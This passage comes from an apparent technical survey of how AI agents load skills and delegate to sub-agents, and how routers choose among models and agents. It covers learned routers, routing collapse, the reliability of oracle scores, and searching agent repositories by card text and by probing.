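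In JitSkill, software makes the choice at each step, whereas Dai, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Venus*, let the agent search a library of 965,000 skills whenever it decides that it needs one. They tested this on 250 tasks selected because the right skills help with them. Qwen3.8-27B scored 32.7% without skills, 71.5% with its own searches and 82.5% with the right skills already installed. It searched about 3.4 times per task, but only about once per task on *SkillsBench*, where even the best search model found just 31% of the relevant skills. An agent that can search doesn't have to read a long list of skills, but it still has to realise that it needs help.

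### Other models and smaller libraries

Agents also under-use skills in much smaller libraries. In *Skill-Use*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave agents one relevant skill and up to 29 others. In the larger libraries, most failures were runs in which the agent loaded no skill, and wrong choices were rare. The main drop came between one skill and ten, with little change between ten and 30.

How often agents load skills depends on both the model and the harness. In Han and colleagues' main test, GPT-5.5 loaded the relevant skill in 97% of runs in both Claude Code and Codex, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 32% of runs in Claude Code and 65% in Codex. Putting the full instructions in the prompt mainly helped the models that seldom opened them. *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) reports that, with the same harness and 83 skills, GPT-5.5 used skills in all 40 audits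 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in none. GPT-5.5 in Codex was also the only set-up whose fault detection improved greatly.

Li and colleagues found that agents differed in how often they loaded skills, even when every added skill suited the task. GPT-5.5 in Codex loaded at least one in 99.2% of runs, compared with 57.9% for Kimi K2.6 in OpenHands. Newer models may therefore have largely overcome under-use in small libraries, but GPT-5.5's results don't show how it would perform with 1,000 irrelevant skills. In *Skill Roulette*, Lee, Lulla and colleagues (2026) have designed a test of two more recent models, Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, with up to 140 other skills. They also point out that if a job needs four skills and an agent loads each with a probability of 60%, independently of the others, it loads all four only 13% of the time.

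Loading more skills doesn't always help, however. Han and colleagues wrote 53 tasks that resembled a skill's topic but did not need its procedure. The models that made the best use of relevant skills tended to be worse at ignoring the skills they didn't need in these tasks. Agents that loaded a relevant skill but followed it poorly also completed less of the task than agents without a skill library.

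### Delegating to separate agents

An agent that can delegate must also notice, while working, when another agent could help. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MS-Eval* with 166 office and research tasks. They judged that delegation would make 89 of the tasks more efficient and was unnecessary for the other 77. In one version of the test, the main agent could call on general helpers, such as an "explorer" and a "coder". In another, it could call on specialised helpers, such as a financial analyst. In a third, it had general helpers but had to make a plan first.

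| Main agent and helpers | Delegated when useful | Delegated when unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, general | 47.2% | 9.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, general, plan first | 84.3% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, specialised | 83.2% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, specialised | 92.2% | 93.5% |
| GLM-5.3, specialised | 91.1% | 64.9% |
| Kimi K3, specialised | 49.5% | 16.8% |
| MiniMax-M3, specialised | 20.3% | 9.0% |

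With general helpers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed to delegate in more than half of the cases where delegating would have helped. Having it plan first and giving it specialised helpers each fixed most of this, but mainly by making it delegate more often whether or not that was useful. GPT-5.6 Sol delegated almost every time. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) likewise attributes heavy delegation to the models' preferences. Its models created sub-agents in between 12% and 89% of runs, and these rates had no clear relation to gains in performance.

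Agents use sub-agents much more reliably when told to than when left to decide for themselves. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test in which six models were explicitly told to use sub-agents and did so in all 600 runs. But to give that instruction sensibly, an operator must first decide that the task needs delegation.

Failing to delegate can also do less harm than failing to load a skill. When Ding and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash near-ideal delegation plans, it solved about as many tasks as a single agent, with about 13% fewer sequential steps but at roughly three times the cost. Kimi K3 missed half of the useful opportunities to delegate, but it was the only model whose delegation improved all three of success, speed and cost.

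An agent that declines to delegate may be making the right decision, because delegation has drawbacks that loading a skill mostly avoids. A skill adds instructions to what the agent already knows, whereas a separate agent needs a description of the job and must send back its findings. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent gain in accuracy from delegating. On questions about events too recent for the main model to know, delegation could lower accuracy substantially, and the same model did much better when it used the tools itself. Recurring causes included distorted requests and information lost between agents. Parallel workers also duplicate effort, because each has to learn about the task from scratch (*SquidAgent*, 2026).

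Too much delegation can also use up the time available for the task. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes a run in Claude Code in which the main agent sent sub-agents to investigate ten areas of a program it had to rebuild. The sub-agents were still investigating at the deadline, and their unfinished work was lost.

Liu and colleagues' findings probably apply best to an agent that reads a long list of agent cards while doing its own task. Such an agent must divide its attention between the cards and the work, as it would with skill descriptions. Ding and colleagues' pools had only three and seven types of helper, too few to test whether under-delegation increases with pool size. A dedicated router, such as the one in Gillespie and Perry's office assistant, has no other work to do, so it is more like the LLM that chooses skills beforehand.

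## Learned routers tested on recorded results

A router can also choose by track record instead of by description. It learns from a table showing which candidates succeeded on past queries, with a row for each query and a column for each candidate, and predicts which candidate will succeed on a new query. Most of this research routes among language models rather than agents, because complete tables are much easier to collect for models. Researchers can also test a router on pools of different sizes by adding or removing columns.

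### How a router learns from a table

To build the table, researchers run every model on every query and grade the answers. They set some queries aside for testing, and an embedding model turns the rest into lists of numbers. The router then learns how these numbers relate to each model's successes and failures, so that it can estimate each model's chance of failing on a new query. Jitkrittum, Narasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference*, give a common rule for the final choice. The router picks the model with the lowest value of

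estimated chance of failure + λ × cost,

where λ sets how much accuracy the operator would give up to save money.

The simplest learned router finds the past queries most similar to a new one, called its nearest neighbours, and counts how many of them each model solved. This example uses five past queries and three models, with two numbers per query instead of the hundreds in a real embedding.

| Past query | Embedding | Small | Coder | Large |
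|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a loop in Python | (1, 9) | fails | solves | solves |
| Write a database query | (2, 8) | solves | solves | solves |
| Debug a sorting function | (2, 9) | fails | solves | fails |
| Translate a menu | (8, 2) | solves | fails | solves |
| Summarise a novel | (9, 1) | fails | fails | solves |

A user now asks for help speeding up a database script, and the embedding model places this query at (3, 8). Its distances from the five past queries, in table order, are 2.2, 1.0, 1.4, 7.8 and 9.2. If the router uses three neighbours, the nearest three are the programming queries. Coder solved all three, Large solved two and Small solved one, so the router picks Coder.

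The router's choice depends on how many neighbours it uses. With one, the three models tie because all of them solved the database query. With all five, Large has the best record (four successes to Coder's three), even though the queries about a menu and a novel have little bearing on database scripts. A router that averages over too many queries therefore tends to choose the model with the best overall record.

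Cost can change the choice again. Suppose a thousand queries cost $1 with Small, $2 with Coder and $10 with Large, and λ is 0.05 per dollar. With five neighbours, the totals are 0.6 + 0.05 = 0.65 for Small, 0.4 + 0.10 = 0.50 for Coder and 0.2 + 0.50 = 0.70 for Large, so the router picks Coder, which has the lowest total.

### Other designs, and what happens when the pool changes

A linear router estimates how likely a model is to fail on a query by multiplying each number in the query's embedding by a weight and adding up the results. Each model has its own set of weights. Jitkrittum and colleagues' embeddings have 768 numbers, so a linear router for 1,000 models would need 768,000 weights.

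A classifier learns to pick a suitable model directly, without making these separate estimates. It has one output for each model in the pool.

A factorised router gives each model a short list of numbers and converts each query into a list of the same length. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, so a model scores well if its list matches the query's. If the first number stood for programming and the second for writing, Coder might have (0.9, 0.1) and a programming query (1, 0), which gives a score of 0.9. The router actually learns the numbers from the table, and they don't have labels like these. Models with similar records get similar lists, so the router needs fewer numbers per model than a linear router does.

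These designs differ in how easily they can take in a new model.

| Design | What it stores about each model | What a new model requires |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | Results on past queries | Results on those queries, but no retraining |
| Linear | Its own weights | Results on many queries, then fitting its weights |
| Classifier | One output | Results on many queries, then retraining |
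| Factorised | A short list of numbers | Results on many queries, then fitting its list or retraining |
| UniRoute | Error rates on groups of queries | Results on a small probe set, but no retraining |

Removing a model is simpler than adding one, since most routers can ignore the removed model. Some newer designs still need an update when a model is added. *Breaking the Tie* (2026) describes a router that learns from average success rates across groups of similar queries, and its operator has to recalculate these rates for each new model.

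UniRoute, the router that Jitkrittum and colleagues developed at Google, avoids retraining by describing every model through its mistakes. It works in four steps:

1. A clustering method sorts a large set of past queries into groups with similar embeddings. This step needs no answers or grades.
2. The operator sorts a small set of graded questions, the probe set, into the same groups.
3. Each new model answers the probe set, and the router records its error rate in each group.
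4. When a query arrives, the router finds its group and picks the model with the lowest error rate there, after adding the cost term.

If the five queries above were the probe set, they would form a programming group and a writing group. Coder's error rates would be (0, 1) and Large's (1/3, 0). A new model that failed one programming query and no writing queries would also get (1/3, 0). The router could use the new model immediately but would treat it exactly like Large, even if the two failed on different programming queries.

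Jitkrittum and colleagues tested UniRoute on EmbedLLM, a collection of results from 112 models. They used about two-thirds of the models to develop the router and treated the rest, more than 30, as new models. UniRoute did almost as well as a router trained on the results of every model. It also worked fairly well when the queries changed. When they built the router from chat conversations and tested it on EmbedLLM, its accuracy peaked at 54.5%, compared with 51.9% for a method that ignores the query. A version that grouped queries by seven yes-or-no features, such as whether they need several steps of reasoning, reached 55.8%.

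However, a probe set may be too small for a very large pool. If 500 questions fall evenly into 20 groups, each model's error rate on a group is based on 25 answers. Among 1,000 models that each had a 50% chance of answering correctly, the luckiest in each group would appear to be about 81% accurate, another case of the optimizer's curse. Jitkrittum and colleagues also prove a limit on how much accuracy their method can lose compared with the best possible router. The limit depends on the largest difference between any model's error rate on a group and its error rate on the individual query. Adding models can increase this difference but not reduce it, so the guarantee can weaken as the pool grows, even if actual performance does not.

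The probe set also takes longer to run on agents than on models. At 15 minutes per task, 500 tasks take 125 hours of running time for each agent, and the operator has to repeat them whenever the owner changes the agent's tools or underlying model.

### Routers that choose agents and teams

Routers for agents often narrow the pool before comparing agents in detail. MoMA, the China Mobile router described by Guo and colleagues, masks agents outside the categories that match a request, so the LLM making the final choice cannot select them. If no agent suits the request, MoMA weighs predicted quality against cost to pick a language model to handle it.

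MasRouter (Yue, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) assembles a team of agents for each query. It first decides how the agents will work together (in a chain or a debate, for example), then which roles the team needs, and finally which language model will fill each role. If there are five ways to work together, 20 roles and five models, a team of four has 5 × (20 × 5)⁴, or 500 million, possible versions. Deciding one thing at a time means comparing only 5 + (4 × 20) + (4 × 5), or 105, options.

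When a router chooses a team in stages, a poor early choice limits the later ones, as in hierarchical routing. A complete table of results is also impossible, since nobody can run 500 million teams on every query. A router for teams has to learn from the few it tries, so the evidence from complete tables applies to it only indirectly.

### RouterEval and the promise of larger pools

The most optimistic evidence about large pools comes from Huang, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *RouterEval*. They collected more than 200 million results from over 8,500 models, most of them small and open, on 12 benchmarks. For each pool size, they drew 100 random sets of models and scored an artificial router on them. With probability p this router made the oracle's choice, and otherwise it picked a model at random. Its expected accuracy is therefore

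p × oracle's accuracy + (1 − p) × average model's accuracy.

The value of p ranges from 0, where the router chooses at random, to 1, where it matches the oracle. When p was at least 0.5, accuracy rose quickly as the pool grew. With a high enough p, a pool of three to ten models could outperform a strong reference model such as GPT-4.

This rise follows from the formula. Adding randomly drawn models doesn't change the pool's expected mean accuracy and can only raise the oracle's accuracy, so a router with fixed p must improve. The experiment measures how much a router of constant strength gains from a larger pool, but it can't test whether a real router's strength stays constant when it has more models to tell apart.

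Huang and colleagues also trained real routers, and their main results cover pools of three and five models. The results below are for their linear router, averaged over the 12 benchmarks.

| | Three models | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 53.4% | 51.7% |
| Linear router | 61.8% | 61.7% |
| Oracle | 78.5% | 83.8% |

The oracle gained five points, but the linear router gained nothing, and its p fell from 0.34 to 0.31. In both cases the router was about as accurate as always using the best single model in the pool. The comparison is imperfect because the average model was slightly weaker in the larger pools and several benchmarks had fewer than 100 test questions. Huang and colleagues also chose these pools to maximize the oracle's score, which widens the gap between the oracle and the trained routers.

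The dial can also overstate a router's skill. In the 20-model pool from *LLMRouterBench*, always using the best single model, without looking at the query, corresponds to a p of 0.45, while the best learned router had a p of 0.54.

### Why trained routers bunch together

Poor design doesn't seem to explain why routers fell short, since some designs would then do much better than others. In *The Routing Plateau*, the top five of 21 methods differed by only 0.22 percentage points on average over five benchmarks, and the best results were 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle's. Nearest-neighbour routing was among the leading methods on every benchmark.

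Pairs of leading routers chose different models for up to 70% of queries, but within a pair, each solved about the same number of queries that the other missed. The routers all preferred models that are strong overall. Their choices hardly changed on hard queries, which only a minority of the models could answer, even though the models that answered those queries correctly were spread much more evenly across the pool. Hard queries made up 9% to 43% of each benchmark but accounted for 53% to 81% of the gap to the oracle.

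Li and colleagues found the same weakness in *LLMRouterBench*, where the leading routers seem able to identify a question's subject, such as mathematics, but not which model will answer that particular question correctly. Overall, these routers did about as well as a rule that sends every question in a dataset to the model with the best record on that dataset. On questions that at most three of the 20 models answered correctly, two leading routers picked a correct model only 23% and 25% of the time, compared with at most 15% for random choice.

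More training helps a little. *The Routing Plateau* expanded the training data from 23,027 queries to 302,371 and used a larger embedding model adjusted for routing. Eight routers improved by 1.24 points on average but remained 13.3 points below the oracle. A nearest-neighbour router with the same data and embedding model, but without the adjustment, matched their average accuracy.

Each of these pools had a fixed size, but comparing benchmarks gives some evidence about larger pools. A typical router was about 31 points below the oracle on EmbedLLM, which has 112 models, and 10 to 16 points below it on the other four benchmarks, three of which have between 9 and 13 models. EmbedLLM also has a much larger share of hard queries, so pool size may not be the cause of its larger gap.

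There is reason to expect the gap to widen, though. In the nine-model benchmark, when one model had answered a query correctly and another had not, routers gave the correct model the higher score only about two-thirds of the time. Suppose only one model is right and the router chooses by Luce's choice rule, with the right model twice as likely to be picked as any given wrong one. The router would then pick the right model 20% of the time among nine models and 2% among 100.

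### How many models are worth having

Adding models also brings smaller and smaller gains for the oracle. When Li and colleagues varied the pool, the oracle consistently scored higher with the models that had the highest average accuracy than with a random pool of the same size, and a small selected pool could beat a larger random one. This shows that a small pool can contain most of the useful ability. Trained routers might benefit even more from small pools, because they would have fewer ways to go wrong, but this comparison did not test that.

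Results from commercial routers suggest that a large pool does not guarantee quality. Li and colleagues found that OpenRouter's router, which chooses from a much larger pool than theirs, was 24.7% less accurate in relative terms than the best single model. But the best router in their test of 13 leading models was up to 4% more accurate than the best single model, and the largest cost saving at equal accuracy was 31.7%.

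Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, compared six commercial routers with a random mix of two models, one cheap and one expensive. They set the mix to cost the same as the router being tested. Suppose the cheap model costs $2 per thousand queries and is 70% accurate, and the expensive one costs $50 and is 72% accurate. Sending a random quarter of queries to the expensive model and the rest to the cheap one costs $14 per thousand and gives 70.5% accuracy. A router that costs $14 is worth using only if it is more accurate than that.

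None of the six routers beat the random mix in any of 14 settings. They fell short by anywhere from one point, which could be chance, to 10.5 points for Orca, which spread each type of question over dozens of models. The random mix used Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5. It is hard to beat because Gemini was only 1.6 points less accurate than Opus and cost 96% less. When a good cheap model is available, almost any other choice either costs more or is less accurate.

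Wang and colleagues then tested how much a larger pool could help under ideal conditions. They gave a router the true difficulty of every question, measured by how many of 26 models failed it, and let it send harder questions to stronger models. For each budget, they searched for the best set of models and the best difficulty levels for switching between them. A pool of two was never more than one percentage point worse than the best pool of any size. The test was generous to the router because they chose the models and switching points using the same questions they scored it on.

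This one-point limit applies only to routers that sort questions by difficulty. It doesn't apply to an oracle, which can use a weak model on the rare question that only the weak model gets right. To check whether models have such specialities, Wang and colleagues predicted each model's success from one number for its ability and one for the question's difficulty. They then added eight more numbers for different kinds of ability. Prediction error fell only from 0.27 to 0.24, so a model that was good at one kind of question was generally good at the others. Specialities mattered more in an older, more varied set of 13 models, where routing by the source of the question worked better than routing by difficulty.

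Agents with different tools are more like specialists. An email agent can't book a flight, however capable its model is. An office assistant therefore needs more than two agents, even though two general-purpose models may be enough for answering questions. Wang and colleagues' result applies more directly to a pool in which many agents offer the same service using different models.

### Routing collapse

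Routers also tend to send too many queries to the most expensive model, a problem researchers call routing collapse. In *When LLM Routers Overpay*, Lai, Chen and Ye (2026) tested routers on 11 models at different budgets. When the budget was large, several routers sent nearly every query to GPT-4, the strongest and most expensive model. An oracle that always used the cheapest suitable model needed GPT-4 for fewer than 20% of queries.

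One explanation is that small errors in a router's scores decide between models that are almost equally good. *Breaking the Tie* attributes these errors to noise in the training data, since a single success or failure does not reliably predict how a model handles similar queries. Near-ties are common. On three of the four benchmarks that Lai and colleagues used, over 93% of queries had equally good models at different prices.

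But random errors are as likely to favour a cheap model as an expensive one. Lai and colleagues confirmed this by adding random errors to artificial scores. When a cheap and an expensive model were equally good, the router picked the expensive one about half the time. When they then gave each model a small fixed bonus that reflected its overall ability, the router picked the expensive one 68% to 79% of the time. When they assigned the same bonuses to models at random, that share went back to about half.

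Trained routers had a built-in bonus of this kind. A nearest-neighbour router preferred the expensive model in 79% of such cases. When Lai and colleagues replaced the router's scores with each model's average score over all queries, the share rose to 95%. When they removed the averages and kept only the variation between queries, the preference disappeared. Using more neighbours strengthened the preference, just as averaging over all five queries favoured Large in the example above.

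So a router can overpay when models are nearly tied, and a general bias toward strong models means it tends to choose those. Even without that bias, random errors can waste money in a large pool. If ten models are equally good on a query and the router picks one at random, it gets the cheapest only one time in ten.

The direction of the collapse depends on how researchers label the training data. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, Garg and Sagtani (2026) trained classifiers to pick, from four models, the cheapest one that could answer each query. The smallest model was the correct label for 79% of queries, and standard classifiers learned to pick it every time. The classifiers did the same when random numbers replaced the information about the queries, which shows that the label imbalance was enough to cause the collapse.

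Lai and colleagues' own router, EquiRouter, learns to rank better models higher and to prefer the cheaper of two equally good ones. It matched the strongest single model at 5% to 22% lower cost, depending on the benchmark. The preference for cheaper models explains little of this saving, because removing it raised the cost of matching the strongest model by at most 1.5% of that model's cost.

### How far to trust the oracle

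The gap to the oracle looks large partly because the oracle's score includes lucky guesses, as in Chen's example of ten unreliable models. If ten models guess independently on questions with four options, the oracle scores 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%, but no router could beat 25% unless it could identify the correct answers itself.

In *RouterEval*, Huang and colleagues selected ten weak models that each scored at most 30% on MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge. The oracle scored 95% with them, which Huang and colleagues take as evidence that weak models can complement one another. But the oracle would score almost as high with ten models guessing at random, so its score isn't evidence of complementary knowledge, though the models may have some.

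Huang and colleagues also argue that the oracle's performance is learnable because at least 10³⁰ different routers would achieve it in every pool they built. But there can be that many perfect routers when just two models are right on each of 100 questions, since a router can choose either one each time, giving 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations. The count doesn't show that a router can predict from a question's wording which models will be right.

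Running each model several times per query removes only some of the luck. *The Routing Plateau* ran each model ten times per query and counted it as correct if most of its answers were right. The oracle's accuracy fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, and about 93% of the gap to the best router remained, so luck that varies from run to run explains little of that gap. But repetition doesn't remove guesses that stay the same every time. If four models know nothing and each always picks a different option from A to D, each scores about 25% however often the test is repeated, while the oracle scores 100% because one of the models is always right.

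Grading errors also distort the recorded results. Garg and Sagtani ran four models from Google's Gemma 4 family on 51,689 queries and had an LLM grade the answers. By its grades, none of the four models could answer 17% of the queries. They then checked two multiple-choice tests against the official answers. On MMLU, the LLM judge had marked only 58.3% of the largest model's answers as fully correct, while 82.1% of those with a readable choice matched the official answer. On a medical test, the judge's figure was too high, at 88.8% instead of 83.3%, apparently because it rewarded fluent medical prose. Garg and Sagtani had also set low limits on answer length, which cut off 65% of responses on MMLU and 57% on the medical test.

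These errors can make routing look either more or less worthwhile. On MMLU, the largest model beat the smallest by 15.9 points by the judge's grades and 28.9 points by the official answers. On the medical test, the gap was 50.7 points by the judge's grades and 40.4 by the official answers. Garg and Sagtani conclude that published estimates of the potential gains from routing are substantially inflated, but their MMLU result suggests the opposite.

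A high oracle score is better evidence that the agents in the pool differ in useful ways when the tasks are hard to solve by guessing. A program that passes a thorough set of tests is very unlikely to be a lucky guess, and the same is true of a correct result on many tasks for full agents.

### Why the oracle improves when routers do not

The optimistic and pessimistic results are compatible because a new model raises the oracle's score only on queries that no other model in the pool answers correctly, and trained routers do worst on queries that only one model gets right. Some of those correct answers will also be lucky guesses that no router could predict.

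Suppose a new model adds two points to the oracle's score, and the router picks it for a quarter of the queries that only the new model answers correctly. The router's score then rises by half a point. A quarter is probably generous, given the results on questions that at most three models could answer. If the router also sends the new model 5% of its other queries, and the new model is ten points less accurate on those than the model it replaces, the router loses half a point, which cancels the gain.

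Huang and colleagues' linear router was 61.7% accurate with five models, compared with 51.7% for random choice and 83.8% for the oracle. Its p, the share of the gap between random choice and the oracle that it closed, was therefore 0.31. If a much larger pool raised the oracle to 95% and left the average model unchanged, the router would become more accurate only if p stayed above 0.23. The larger pool would therefore make the router less accurate if p fell by more than about a quarter.

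Whether p falls that far depends on how clearly a query shows which candidate should handle it. When an office assistant gains its first flight-booking agent, the words "book a flight" identify the right choice, so the router can get most of the agent's benefit. A tenth general-purpose model may solve a few queries that the other nine can't, but the router may not be able to tell which ones from their wording.

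## Searching repositories of thousands of agents and models

Learned routers need records of how agents performed, but nobody has run every agent in a large public repository on a common set of tasks. A router choosing among thousands of unfamiliar agents therefore has to search their cards for agents that seem to suit the request.

### How card search works

The agents Wu and colleagues collected include JAVA Code Guide, which is described as "A JAVA development assistant focusing on coding standards and quality". Its card also lists sample requests, such as "Review my JAVA code snippet".

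Keyword methods such as BM25 give more weight to rare words. Maldonado Cárdenas, Astudillo and da Fonseca (2026), in *SSR*, describe a simple version that needs no training. If a registry (a searchable collection of cards) has N cards and a word appears on d of them, the word's weight is

ln((N + 1)/(d + 1)) + 1.

A card's score is the sum of the weights of the words it shares with the request. SSR also counts pairs of neighbouring words, which this example leaves out.

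Suppose a registry has 1,000 cards, and "Java" appears on 9 of them, "review" on 49 and "code" on 199. The weights are then 5.6, 4.0 and 2.6. For the request "Review my Java code", the name and description of JAVA Code Guide match "Java" and "code", for a score of 8.2. A general code review agent matches "review" and "code" and scores 6.6. If the search also covers the sample requests, JAVA Code Guide matches all three words and scores 12.2.

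Keyword search fails when the request and the card use different words. "Tidy up my Spring Boot service" is a job for a Java agent, but it shares no useful word with that agent's card. An embedding search can still find the card, because Spring Boot is a Java framework, so the two texts have related meanings. But it embeds each card before the request arrives, so it can't focus on the details that matter for that request.

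A reranker is a model that reads a request together with the card describing an agent or model. It has to process every card again for each new request, which would take too long for thousands of cards. Search systems therefore often use a fast method to find a few dozen candidates, then a reranker to rank them.

### Scoring a ranked list

Researchers often score ranked lists by normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG). They divide each agent's suitability value by log₂(position + 1), so the first agent counts in full, the second 63% and the third half. They then add up the results and divide by the total for the best possible order. nDCG@5 counts only the first five positions.

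Suppose agent A is fully suitable (worth 1), B is partly suitable (0.5) and C is unsuitable (0). A search that ranks them C, A, B gets 0 + 0.63 + 0.25 = 0.88. The best order, A, B, C, gets 1 + 0.32 + 0 = 1.32, so the search's nDCG is 0.88/1.32, or 0.67. Shuffling the three agents at random would give a higher score, 0.81 on average, so an nDCG score means little without the score for a random order.

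### Results from nearly 10,000 agents

Wu and colleagues gathered 9,759 agents from OpenAI's GPT Store, Google Cloud Marketplace and the platform agent.ai, and could run 7,867 of them. An LLM used the agents' documentation to write 2,952 specific queries, 500 of which combine two to four jobs. The benchmark also has 259 broad task descriptions, such as "Monitor, summarize, and compare news and web sources". These are too vague to run directly, so the researchers judged agents on each one by their results on about ten related specific queries.

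In total, they ran agents 66,740 times and had an LLM grade the results. Three human annotators checked 500 of the runs and judged the LLM 97% accurate on whether the agent had succeeded.

The paper's best reported precision at 5 (the share of the first five agents that are suitable) is 38% for queries and 23% for descriptions. These figures are probably mislabelled precision at 1 (the share of first-ranked agents that are suitable). For the best method on queries, recall nearly quadruples between the columns labelled 5 and 10, from 2.9% to 11.0%, while precision drops from 38% to 29%. At those precisions, the first ten agents would include only 57% more suitable agents than the first five, whereas the first five would include almost four times as many as the first agent alone, which matches the rise in recall. The table below relabels the columns accordingly.

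| Search method | Queries, first agent | Queries, first five | Descriptions, first agent | Descriptions, first five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keywords) | 32.4% | 24.6% | 16.3% | 12.5% |
| BGE (general embedding) | 31.8% | 26.5% | 23.1% | 18.1% |
| Qwen 8B (larger general embedding) | 25.3% | 21.3% | 20.7% | 18.1% |
| Tool-Embed (trained to find tools) | 34.0% | 26.4% | 21.2% | 19.8% |
| ToolRet (trained to find tools) | 37.5% | 29.4% | 21.2% | 19.1% |

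Even with the best method, the first agent on the list was unsuitable for more than 60% of specific queries and more than three-quarters of broad descriptions. For broad descriptions, even a list of 20 agents included a successful agent for every related query at most 3.4% of the time.

Keyword search probably did well on the specific queries because an LLM had written them from the agents' documentation, so they shared words with the cards. Wu and colleagues also tested two existing benchmarks, the expert-level academic questions of Humanity's Last Exam and a set of financial research tasks. The agent BM25 ranked first was suitable for only 4% of the academic questions and 6% of the financial tasks, compared with 25% and 24% for ToolRet. The researchers point out that the repository may have no good agent for some of these questions. That would lower every method's score, but it doesn't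 explain why BM25's score fell so much more than ToolRet's.

### Agents that nobody ran

Running all 7,867 available agents on all 2,952 queries would have taken about 23 million runs. Wu and colleagues did about 0.3% of those runs, testing each query only on the 20 agents that ranked highest on a combination of BM25, BGE and ToolRet scores.

An agent outside those 20 has no result for the query, so a search method gets no credit for finding it, even if the agent would have worked. This makes precision look lower than it is and favours the three methods that chose the 20 agents, since their top choices were the most likely to have a result. Those methods took three of the four highest places on specific queries. The larger Qwen model came well behind them, but some of its top choices may have been good agents that nobody ran.

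Recall has the opposite problem, because it counts only the known suitable agents, and there may be many more that nobody knows about.

The researchers also dropped queries on which none or all of the agents they ran succeeded. If the only capable agent had an unusual card and missed the top 20, its query was dropped too. So the results can't show how often a repository of this size has a suitable agent that search would miss completely, which may be the most important kind of failure in a large pool.

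### When the card is a poor guide to the agent

A second test avoids much of this problem by giving rerankers 20 agents whose results are already known. Each reranker reads the agents' cards and tries to rank the most successful agents first. The best reranker, which used GPT-5.2, scored an nDCG@5 of about 65 out of 100 on both queries and descriptions, while a random order scored 51 on queries and 48 on descriptions. The best reranker therefore closed only about 30% of the gap between a random order and a perfect one. One small reranker did slightly worse than random on queries.

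Wu and colleagues conclude that an agent's documentation often doesn't match its performance. Some of the remaining gap may instead be due to luck. With about 23 runs per query, most agents had only one attempt at each, so the "perfect" order includes agents that happened to succeed once. However, the scoring partly rewards agreement with the documentation. An agent that succeeds at something its documentation doesn't cover gets a reduced score, for example half, because the researchers consider such successes less reliable. A ranking based only on results might be even harder to predict from the documentation.

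Language models provide stronger evidence because each one is easier to test many times. *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* (Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen, 2026) tested more than 2,000 models from Hugging Face, a public repository with over two million. Each was a variant of one of four popular models and answered 2,500 questions. The researchers looked for "hidden gems", models that are in the top 1% for performance but not for downloads, and that outperform every model in the top 1% for downloads.

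All four families contained such models. The best variant of Llama 3.1 8B answered 96.0% of the mathematics questions correctly, compared with 83.2% for the best popular version, at the same running cost. More than 90% of the hidden gems had no documentation of their performance on the tasks they were good at, so no search over descriptions could have identified them.

Picking the best of several hundred models exaggerates the gains, because the top score is likely to be partly luck (the optimizer's curse). The overall gain of 0.8 percentage points in one family could be luck, but a gain of 12.8 points in mathematics is much too large to be mainly luck.

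A card can also describe a tool or agent that no longer works. Chen and Liao (2026), in *RATED*, collected 5,172 tools from four agent platforms and found that more than half had serious flaws, such as broken links or missing authentication. They then simulated an outage that disabled 30% of the tools needed for their test requests. A standard tool search, which only compared descriptions, chose a disabled tool 86.2% of the time. Their system, which also learned from failed calls, did so 2.9% of the time.

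Most of that improvement came from a better search model. With feedback, the same system chose a disabled tool 2.9% of the time, down from 19.4% without it. A much simpler rule, which permanently excluded any tool after one failed call, lowered this to 1.9% but completed slightly fewer requests (80.2% against 82.1%). The simulated outage never ended, which favored this rule. In practice, a permanent ban would also exclude tools that failed once and then recovered. Chen and Liao's system uses a version of LinUCB that gives older results less weight, so it can revise its assessment of a tool.

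### Trying agents before ranking them

If the cards are unreliable, the router can give each candidate a small test, which Wu and colleagues call probing. An LLM writes test queries related to the task, the candidates answer them, and an LLM scores the answers from 1 to 5. The reranker then uses these scores alongside the cards.

They tested probing on 100 broad task descriptions, with these results for nDCG@5:

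| Reranker | Cards only | With probing | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE Reranker v2 | 57.93 | 58.16 | +0.4% |
| Tool-Rank 8B | 60.82 | 61.71 | +1.5% |
| Qwen Reranker 4B | 60.96 | 61.91 | +1.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.25 | 59.60 | −2.7% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that probing can "substantially improve ranking quality", but none of the gains reached one point when they counted the first five agents, and the strongest reranker got worse. When they counted the first ten, all four rerankers improved, by less than 1%. These changes are too small to establish that probing helps, and probing requires running every candidate before the task starts.

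Probing may have had little effect because a few test answers are weak evidence of an agent's success rate, and because the test used the 20 agents with the best results for each task. Probing might be more useful on an ordinary shortlist, where it could rule out agents that don't work at all. Wu and colleagues found that probing helped most when the candidates' answers varied in quality.

Kahana and colleagues test models more extensively. They give every model the same few questions, keep only the best 100, and then repeatedly drop the weaker half while asking the rest more questions. If the questions differed between models, a weak model could do well by getting easy ones. The large first cut works because most uploaded models are poor or broken and fail quickly.

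With an average of 50 questions per model, the chosen model's average rank was between 1.6 and 3.6, depending on the family. Dividing the same number of questions equally among the models gave average ranks between 17 and 115. Even with ten questions per model, the chosen model beat the popular versions on average.

Asking 2,000 models 50 questions each requires 100,000 answers, which language models can produce quickly. The same number of 15-minute agent runs would take almost three years of running time.

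### Searching for what an agent contains

Search can improve without test runs if it covers more than one description per agent. An agent with 30 tools may have a card that describes it only as a productivity assistant, which is a weak match for the request "email the team". The description of one of its tools may be a much better match.

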